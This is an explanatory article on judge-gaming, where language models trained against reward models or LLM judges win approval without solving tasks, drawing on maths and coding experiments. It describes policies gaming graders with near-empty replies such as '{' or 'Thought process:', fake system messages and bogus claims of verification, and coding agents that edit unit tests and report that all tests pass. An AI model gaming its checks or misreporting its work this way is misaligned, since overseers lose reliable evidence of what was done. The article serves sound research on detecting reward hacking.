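# Judge-gaming: when models trained on preferences learn to pass the judge instead of completing the task

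## What does it mean to pass a judge without completing the task?

Judge-gaming is a training failure in which a language model learns to win more approval without a matching rise in completed tasks. Developers refine many language models by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The *judge*, which scores the answers, can be a person, a reward model (a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer), or a language model instructed to grade. Judge-gaming is a form of *reward hacking*, which covers every way of gaining reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure.

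*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from training a policy with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on grade-school maths. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the question was how many they drew in total. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, and it wrote the correct sum, 5 + 8 + 28, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored this solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and so accepted it. This judge was *reference-free*, meaning that it received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A *reference-based* judge also receives the correct answer.

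### The training loop

The policy in Wang's experiment wrote eight answers to each of eight problems at every training step. The judge then received each problem with one answer and was asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. The reward was a number between 0 and 1, computed from how much more probability the judge put on Yes than on No. An update then changed the policy's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely, while the judge stayed frozen. The loop ran for 150 to 250 steps. The wrong total of 31 appeared at step 57, and the reward calculation never used the number 41.

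Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both people and a model as judges. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, whose work included ranking several answers to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then optimised the policy against the reward model's score. People therefore judged a sample of answers, while the reward model scored everything the policy wrote during optimisation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such a reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

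In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparison. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model pick the less harmful of two answers using a short list of written principles. They trained a preference model on those picks, mixed with human picks for helpfulness, and optimised the policy against it. More recent work often skips the preference model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked a language-model judge for eight separate verdicts on each answer and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six out of eight gave 0.75.

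*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for the pairs the model ranks most wrongly. The judge affects training only by deciding which answer in each pair is preferred. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used DPO in a loop with no outside judge. A model wrote four answers to each question, graded them itself, and trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer.

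Wang's loop used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method scores several answers to one prompt and reinforces each by how far it beats its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the eight answers to the picture problem had an average reward of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The answer 31, which is wrong but scored 0.82, would get an advantage of 1.1. A correct answer that the judge scored at 0.70 would get 0.5, so the update would push the policy harder towards 31.

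Two other methods can work without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. In self-refinement, a model criticises a draft and rewrites it to address the criticism, sometimes repeatedly. Bai and colleagues used a version of self-refinement as the first stage of their method and then trained a model on the final drafts, so the critic's standards shaped the training data.

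Developers would not need a judge if a program could check the work. Where one can, they use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the program compares the answer with a known result or runs a set of tests. No program can grade an essay or a long research report. In the blog post accompanying the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that even programming has this problem, since a good coding agent writes code that other people can maintain, and passing the tests does not establish that. People could read the code, but a single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), which is too much for fast human grading.

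To find out whether a policy is gaming a judge, researchers need a *ground-truth check*, a test of real success that neither the policy nor the judge sees, but the tasks that most need a judge lack such a check. Kenton and colleagues, Wang, and Zhou all ran their training on maths problems with known answers and withheld the answers from the judge. This made their measurements clean, but researchers can only infer how well the results carry over to essays and open-ended research.

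### Four cases and three rates

A judge can accept or reject an answer whether or not the task was done, and Zhou's experiment provides figures for all four combinations. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answering grade-school maths problems in a format that kept its accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. Zhou's rates from before any training against the judge give the following counts per 1,000 problems.

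| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | about 201 | about 8 | 209 |
| Task not done | about 515 | about 276 | 791 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts: 201 out of 209, or 96%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 515 out of 791, or 65%. The judge's pass rate is everything it accepts, 716 out of 1,000, and the true success rate is 209 out of 1,000. The *judge–truth gap* is the first minus the second, about 0.51. In terms of the other rates, as Zhou derives it,

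$$\text{gap} = (1 - s)\,\text{FPR} - s\,(1 - \text{TPR})$$

where *s* is the true success rate, FPR the false-positive rate and TPR the true-positive rate. The first term counts wrong answers that got through and the second counts right answers that did not. It follows that the gap can never exceed 1 − *s*. A policy that already solves nearly everything has few wrong answers left for the judge to accept.

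Zhou then ran the self-grading loop. The pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 on average over three runs, while true success went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between the two grew to about 0.74, close to its ceiling of 0.79.

A gap near zero doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because the two terms can cancel. If a policy is right half the time and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the judge passes half of all answers and the gap is zero, even though one verdict in five is wrong. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the table and falls when the judge accepts more wrong answers or rejects more correct ones.

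The lower left cell, accepted but not done, matters most for judge-gaming. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a false positive rewards the policy for an invalid solution. In its experiments, false positives made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings. The upper right cell, done but rejected, is also harmful. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares right answers that one judge rejected and another accepted. Models trained on the rejecting judge refused those answers more often, by 11 percentage points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. The intervals are wide, with lower ends of 1 and 4 points, but the direction suggests that a policy can learn its judge's wrong rejections as well as its wrong approvals.

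### What completion requires beyond approval

A sum is done when the number is right. Most tasks have further requirements, and a judge can miss each of those separately.

The claims in an answer need support. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain nothing that is absent from the input text. Their RLHF-trained model made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for the original GPT-3. Approval and support improved together here, so training against a judge does not always raise approval at the expense of support. However, the trained model had also learned from demonstrations written by people, and the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect. The ground-truth check in such cases is to compare each claim with its source, which a judge that reads only the finished answer cannot do.

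An agent that books a flight or edits a database has completed its task only if its actions had the effect it reports. The judge usually works from a *trace*, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, tool outputs and final report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language-model judges took long and complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion, even when no call had changed anything. For example, an agent can produce a long trace by looking up a record ten times without ever editing it. On one benchmark of customer-service agents, no judge in that work scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full specification of the task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ground-truth check would inspect the database instead of the trace.

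Some results also have to hold up later. A program can work when delivered and break the first time someone changes it. A student can like a study plan and then fail the exam. Even a judge with full access to the sources and the database can only predict these outcomes, because they have not happened yet. Checking them requires waiting and measuring again, which is slow, and training loops of several hundred steps leave little time for this.

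### Mistakes, rigged tests and lies

The wrong total of 31 does not establish judge-gaming by itself, because judge-gaming shows up as a trend across many answers. Small models make arithmetic mistakes, and judges sometimes miss them. Wang's judge already accepted about 22% of this policy's wrong answers before training, and nothing shows that the policy would not have written this answer then, or that the judge would have rejected it. The example is relevant because of the run it came from. Over 150 training steps, the judge's acceptance rate for the policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 66% to 78%, while their accuracy was 61% at both the start and the end.

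Even a trend needs a comparison, because something other than the judge's reward might have caused it. Zhou ran the same algorithm on the same data with one change, rewarding answers that matched the known result instead of answers that the judge accepted. Under the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. Under the exact-match reward, the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. This is good evidence that optimising against the judge caused the inflated pass rate, at least in this setting.

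A rising reward can also reflect real learning at first. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, accuracy initially rose along with the reward, then peaked and declined while the reward kept climbing. A developer without the answer key would have seen the reward rise smoothly but not the drop in accuracy.

Gaming a programmatic test is a related failure. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that exploits a flaw in its environment to alter the unit tests meant to check its code. This is reward hacking, but the agent succeeds by changing the test rather than by winning a judge's approval. A developer can prevent it by locking the test files, but there is no similar file to lock when a judge finds certain wrong answers plausible. The two failures can occur together, for instance when training against a judge makes an agent more likely to report that all tests pass after it has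 edited them.

Judge-gaming also doesn't require any intent to deceive. Wang examined 220 answers that judges had accepted and the answer key marked wrong, 20 from each of 11 pairings of policy and judge. A language-model agent sorted them and found that 127 had the wrong plan for the problem, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 had misread a quantity. A few turned out to be correct. The mistakes were ordinary and fluently written, and the answers used no special phrases to trigger acceptance and made no appeals to the judge. In nearly every pairing, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

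Best-of-N selection can widen the gap between passing the judge and completing the task without training the policy or giving it any information about the selection. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then grade them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose the best of 16, the excess was 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

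*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) helps explain this with some algebra. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 9% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, 91% of them are wrong, because nearly all its answers are wrong. An answer accepted only after many failures probably comes from a problem the policy rarely solves. Searching harder for an answer the judge will accept therefore turns up mostly the judge's errors on problems the policy cannot solve.

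## Why does training against a judge reward answers that only look right?

A reference-free judge is given only the problem and the proposed answer. Unless it solves the problem itself, it has to estimate whether the answer is right from how it looks, such as how closely the steps resemble a normal solution. Zhou describes this as scoring plausibility instead of correctness. The two usually coincide, which is why such a judge is useful. But a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a right one, and training makes such answers more common.

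The judge in Zhou's self-grading experiment was the same Qwen3-4B model as the policy, and it solved 93% of the school-maths problems when it wasn't shown a proposed answer. As a judge, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers, although its instructions told it to solve each problem independently. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted about 1%. So inability to do the maths doesn't explain most of these false positives. Zhou's 256-token limit on the judge's verdict may explain some of them, because it left little space for working through a problem.

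### Where the extra approval comes from

The judge's pass rate has two parts, the right answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts:

$$\text{pass rate} = s \times \text{TPR} + (1 - s) \times \text{FPR}$$

As before, *s* is the true success rate. With Zhou's figures from before training, this gives

$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.716$$

A policy can raise this number by solving more problems, or by getting more of its wrong answers accepted. (Getting more of its right answers accepted would hardly help, since the judge already accepts 96% of them.) In one of the three runs, the false-positive rate rose to 0.906 while the true-positive rate stayed at about 0.965. If accuracy does not change at all, the pass rate becomes

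$$0.209 \times 0.965 + 0.791 \times 0.906 = 0.918$$

If the false-positive rate had stayed at 0.651, the policy would have had to raise its accuracy from 21% to about 85% to reach 0.918. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance only from 65% to 96%, because the judge already accepts most wrong answers.

Each training pair in Zhou's loop matched an answer the judge accepted with one it rejected. At the rates above, 72% of accepted answers and 97% of rejected ones were wrong. If the pairs were drawn at random from those two pools, both answers would be wrong in about 70% of them. The real share would differ somewhat, because right and wrong answers cluster by question. When both answers are wrong, the model can learn only which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts.

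The policy and the judge were the same model, so training could have made the judge more lenient. To separate that effect from changes in the answers, Zhou had the original, untrained model grade answers from before and after training on a subset of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Because the judge was identical in both gradings, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation.

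Best-of-N selection widened the gap in Zhou's coding test without any training, and two other sets of generated programs gave similar results. Selection can't create new kinds of error, so the wrong programs that the judge accepts must already occur in the model's ordinary output. On 30 competition-maths problems with a different model, the gap after selection among 16 answers was 0.348, but this figure is less reliable because about a third of the outputs had no readable final answer.

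Zhou's exact-match control showed no such inflation, but it barely raised accuracy either, so the judge can't be the only reason accuracy stayed flat. In a similar control with GRPO, Wang rewarded correct answers, and the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 5.4 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, which Wang could not distinguish from zero. These were short training runs on small models, and even a perfect reward would not have improved them much.

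### How far the gap can grow

Zhou calls the ceiling of 1 − *s* on the judge–truth gap a falsifiable bound, but it is closer to arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 1. What the experiments can show is how near to the ceiling the gap gets. Zhou reports these results for Qwen3 models:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
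| 8B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, varied school maths, normal reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

In the first two rows, the gap comes close to its ceiling. In the first setting, however, the gap was already about 0.51 before training because the judge was lenient towards a policy that was usually wrong. Training against the judge added roughly 0.23.

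The policy was usually wrong because Zhou used an answer format that switched off the model's reasoning. Few developers would train a maths model that way, but the format is a stand-in for a policy working at the edge of its ability, where most of its answers would be wrong anyway. This is a reasonable way to create errors on problems with known answers. However, the mistakes a model makes on easy problems without reasoning may differ from those it makes on hard problems with full reasoning, and a judge might find the latter easier or harder to catch. A harder benchmark doesn't guarantee a large gap either. On difficult competition problems with normal reasoning, the 4B model was right 64% of the time and the gap before training was 0.086.

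A small gap is also weak evidence that the judge is accurate. In the run with normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap stayed at 0.086 because only about one answer in six was wrong. On problems that the policy usually fails, the same false-positive rate would produce a much larger gap.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were true, so there was no inflation. Results also varied when Zhou repeated the self-grading loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed. In three runs the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no detectable change in accuracy. In the other two the pass rate fell slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise. One run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe.

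Self-grading may be an unusually bad case. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions when they check their own work or that of models from the same family. The bias was stronger when the solver's and the checker's solutions were more similar. But the same pattern appeared in Wang's experiments, which used separate, frozen judges. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings of policy and judge where Wang recorded it, but no pairing gained more than 4 points of accuracy on held-out problems, and some lost nearly all their accuracy. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100%.

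### Random errors and errors that a policy can find

A judge that errs at random does much less damage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO training with a grader that accepts every correct answer with one fixed probability and every wrong answer with another. If *b* is the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are wrong, it changes over time as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma} \, b^2 (1 - b)^2$$

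where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except TPR − FPR is positive, so the sign of that difference decides the direction. If the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the wrong answers die out, and extra noise only slows this down. If it accepts wrong answers more often, they take over. Rad and colleagues added artificial noise to the rewards for Python tasks and found that training switched from helping to hurting at the predicted point. The factor (1 − *b*) also matters. When a policy never produces a correct answer to some problem, *b* is 1 and nothing changes, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

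Zhou's judge began with a TPR − FPR of 0.31, so under this model accuracy should have improved slowly, but the difference shrank to 0.06. The model assumes that a judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, whereas real judges accept some kinds more often than others. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of one kind of wrong answer and 35% of another, and the policy writes both equally often. The false-positive rate is then 65%. If training eliminates the second kind, the rate rises to 95%, even though the judge treats each kind as it did before. Rad and colleagues do allow the rates to drift during training, but their equation then gives only the direction of change at each moment and can't predict where training ends.

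*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared graders built with known faults. One flipped rewards at random, and another rejected every correct answer written in English. Others accepted wrong answers that met a simple condition, such as containing a particular keyword or a number close enough to the right one. Random flips and the rule against English delayed learning but had little effect on how good the trained models ended up. The graders that accepted wrong answers under a set condition made training stall or collapse, depending on the condition.

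*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reaches a similar conclusion with some qualifications. Systematic errors do gradual or limited harm if the policy cannot trigger them. Random errors can also lower the final result if training has a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both of which are common in practice. So a developer can't predict how badly training will go just from a false-positive rate measured beforehand. The harm also depends on whether the wrong answers the judge accepts share a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

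The wrong answers a judge accepts on factual questions often have no such feature in common. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* trained models to answer short questions from memory or say they did not know. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions. The models had mostly memorised which wrong answer worked for which question. Training against a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers had the same effect. Afterwards, that grader accepted 83–85% of its model's wrong answers to the training questions and 35–36% of those to new questions, which is chance level.

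Features of style did carry over. When a grader in the same experiments rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This helps explain the maths results, since Zhou and Wang both measured acceptance on questions the policy had not trained on. Whatever made the wrong solutions more convincing must have been general enough to apply to new problems. This is easy to imagine with school maths, because wrong solutions to different problems can follow much the same pattern.

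### The older pattern of gains followed by losses

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The best-known demonstration in language model research is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the team needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

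The researchers described the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs, and took *d* as its square root. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

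where α and β depend on things such as the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Close to the start, the α term dominates and the policy improves. Further out, the β term takes over. For best-of-N the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it began. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on selections from up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it on selections from up to 60,000.

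They also considered whether simple noise could produce such a curve. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the noise is either normally distributed or bounded, then stronger selection on the proxy favours noise as well as quality. The true score rises less than the proxy score, but it never falls. Since the gold score did fall, the proxy's errors must have been more harmful than this, for example large errors on unusual answers that optimisation could reach. This agrees with the later experiments on random and systematic errors in graders.

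The same curve appears with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Models with the loosest limits on that movement peaked after only a quarter of the training data. GPT-4's preference was the measure of quality, so strictly speaking this experiment compares training data with another judge.

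More preference data makes it safe to optimise further, though not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so the policy can move about twice as far, and the best achievable gain rises by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues derived this law in a simplified mathematical setting, and it also fitted their experiments closely.

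Wang distinguishes the new results from this older pattern, in which optimisation helps until it goes too far and stopping early is a sensible remedy. Wang's judges accepted many wrong answers from the first step, and training exploited those errors without first producing a detectable gain in accuracy, so there was no good point at which to stop. Zhou's runs look similar. Over five rounds of self-grading, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not change significantly.

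The older pattern, in which accuracy rises before it declines, still appears in the baseline run by Kenton and colleagues. The policy started at just under 67% on held-out problems and peaked at about 73% under the judge's reward, while a reward based on the correct answers took it to 77%. That policy could still learn a lot from training, and for a while the judge's reward was accurate enough to improve it. In the experiments by Zhou and Wang, even correct rewards barely helped. This difference in how much the policies could still learn may explain why one setup shows a rise and a fall while the others show only a widening gap, but the models, judges and training methods also differed, and nobody has varied this factor alone.

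Even a developer who has the correct answers can mistake one pattern for the other. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings, accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose early and then fell, much like the gold score in the older work. But the sampling involved some randomness. For the smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on these samples rose by 13 points in the first 50 steps. When Wang made the policy choose the most likely token at each step, its accuracy changed by 0.4 points. The policy was giving its usual answers more consistently, with no detectable gain in the problems it could solve.

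## Which weakness of a judge does a model find first?

A reference-based judge has an easier task than the judges described so far because it only checks whether the policy's answer matches the correct one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such judges can still accept replies that contain no answer. One example asks how much money Ali has if he starts with 21 dollars and Leila gives him half of her 100 dollars. The correct answer is 71 dollars, but a judge accepted the reply "Solution" with nothing after it.

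The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. Early in training, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. The policy would write only an opener, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding these replies.

They then tried ten near-empty replies, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Some replies were accepted far more often than these averages on particular question sets. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 58% of the high-school maths problems in the MATH set.

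An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this failure. On real attempts at the same kinds of questions, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Real attempts nearly always contain an answer, so a judge can grade them well and still fail on replies that contain none.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models accepted fewer near-empty replies than the 32B and 72B models. In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the largest models sometimes solve the problem themselves and approve the submission because their own result, rather than the submitted one, matches the correct answer. A later test fits this explanation. When the team removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the correct answer,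 Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on grade-school maths fell from 88% to zero. But on a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so this can't be the full explanation.

The rest of the prompt may also matter. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same 72-billion-parameter model with 13 kinds of junk reply, and it accepted only 1.2% of them on average. Their junk replies were different, but so was their prompt, which left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. Letting the judge reason before its verdict does not reliably fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues did this and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on one general set of questions fell from 51% to 5%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate on grade-school maths rose from 13% to 88%.

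### Flaws that training leaves alone

Tests like these show what a judge would accept, but a policy can earn reward only for replies it writes. This may have mattered in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and a small language model re-checked whatever the program rejected. In one run the re-checker was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and in another it was a version of that model the team had fine-tuned for grading.

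The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training steps the policy began sending it a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. On one problem with the answer 0.3, the judge treated "{" as the set {0.3} and accepted it as equivalent to 0.3. The reward rose sharply, but the success rate eventually fell steeply according to GPT-4o, which the team used as its ground-truth check.

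The original model had similar flaws. When tested directly, it accepted 24% of bare symbols, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version, and it accepted gibberish about twice as often. Yet the policy trained against it exploited neither flaw. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy wasn't strong enough, but a policy with the same starting point had exploited the fine-tuned judge, so lack of strength is at best an incomplete explanation.

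### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler account. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so what counts is how often both happen together. They call this the pattern's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers in each training step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

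Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them are a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy collects about 3.1 rewards per step for writing "{". If 0.5% are just "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 90% of those, it collects about 1.2. The judge is worse at rejecting "Thought process:", but the policy is rewarded for "{" more than twice as often, so "{" should spread first.

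To test this, Lyu and colleagues varied how often a policy writes a pattern without changing the judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of those answers with 14 kinds of junk reply. They made three starting policies this way, and each kind of junk made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. They then measured how often each policy wrote each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, and recorded the exposures before training.

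The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. Three of the runs used a policy without planted junk. A program with access to the correct answers checked the policy's work but had no effect on the reward. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

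Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate spread first in only 6 of them, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often did so in only 2. The 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent observations.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps it took, which makes sense if a model starts exploiting a pattern after a fairly fixed number of rewards. The actual number of rewards varied from 234 to 804. Exploitation of the "{" in the example above would begin at around step 90 on the researchers' fitted line.

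Because planted junk made up a large share of the fine-tuning data in these runs, about a quarter, Lyu and colleagues did six more runs, each with only two kinds of junk that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure and the other had either a higher false-positive rate or a higher writing rate. In all six runs, the pattern with higher exposure spread first, and it did so within the predicted range of steps, though always in the first half of that range. The table gives one run for each pair.

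| Judge | Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure | Spread first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
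| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The main experiment also included the two judges from Huang and colleagues' comparison, and exposure accounts for much of the difference between them. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. (The earlier scores of 30% and 24% were averages over several symbols, which can hide large differences between symbols.) When the same three policies were trained on hard problems against each judge, all three came to exploit the fine-tuned judge, but only one came to exploit the original. That run was also the only one of the original judge's three in which any pattern's exposure reached 1.92, the lowest level at which exploitation began anywhere in the main experiment.

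Fine-tuning alone may not explain the difference, because the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question and the original judge's did not. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that including the question can by itself raise the false-positive rate.

Newer judges can have the same weakness. Among models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85% of problems but hardly any other junk, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost no junk. Lyu and colleagues did not train against Qwen3.8 because they calculated that no pattern's exposure would reach 0.2, even with a planted policy.

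### Why exploitation began only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed a training problem as hard if the original model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if the model solved it five to seven times. They compared twelve pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, exploitation began only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it begin only on the easy ones. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

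The explanation lies in how GRPO compares each answer with its group. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, in a group of eight. If the judge accepts only one answer, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.354} \approx 2.47$$

If the judge accepts seven of the eight, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is the same, so each accepted answer gets

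$$\frac{1 - 0.875}{0.354} \approx 0.35$$

A junk reply that gets through when every other answer fails therefore pushes the policy about seven times as hard as one that gets through alongside six others. The general formula is

$$\text{advantage} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1 - q)}{8q}}$$

where *q* is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The contrast in the real runs was smaller. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones, which gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard set.

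Rejections matter too, because they push the policy away from a pattern. Training makes a pattern more common if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer, and rarer if the judge accepts it less often. A pattern accepted 60% of the time would therefore spread on the hard problems, where the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but become slightly rarer on the easy ones, where it accepts 65%. This would explain why exploitation didn't appear at all on easy problems, rather than just taking longer. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted their score for the average acceptance rate, the adjusted score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than plain exposure did, mainly because it gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems.

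The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so they may have differed in more than difficulty. But the judges accepted junk at the same average rate of 14.7% on both sets, so greater leniency on hard problems can't be the reason.

### Later takeovers and partial patches

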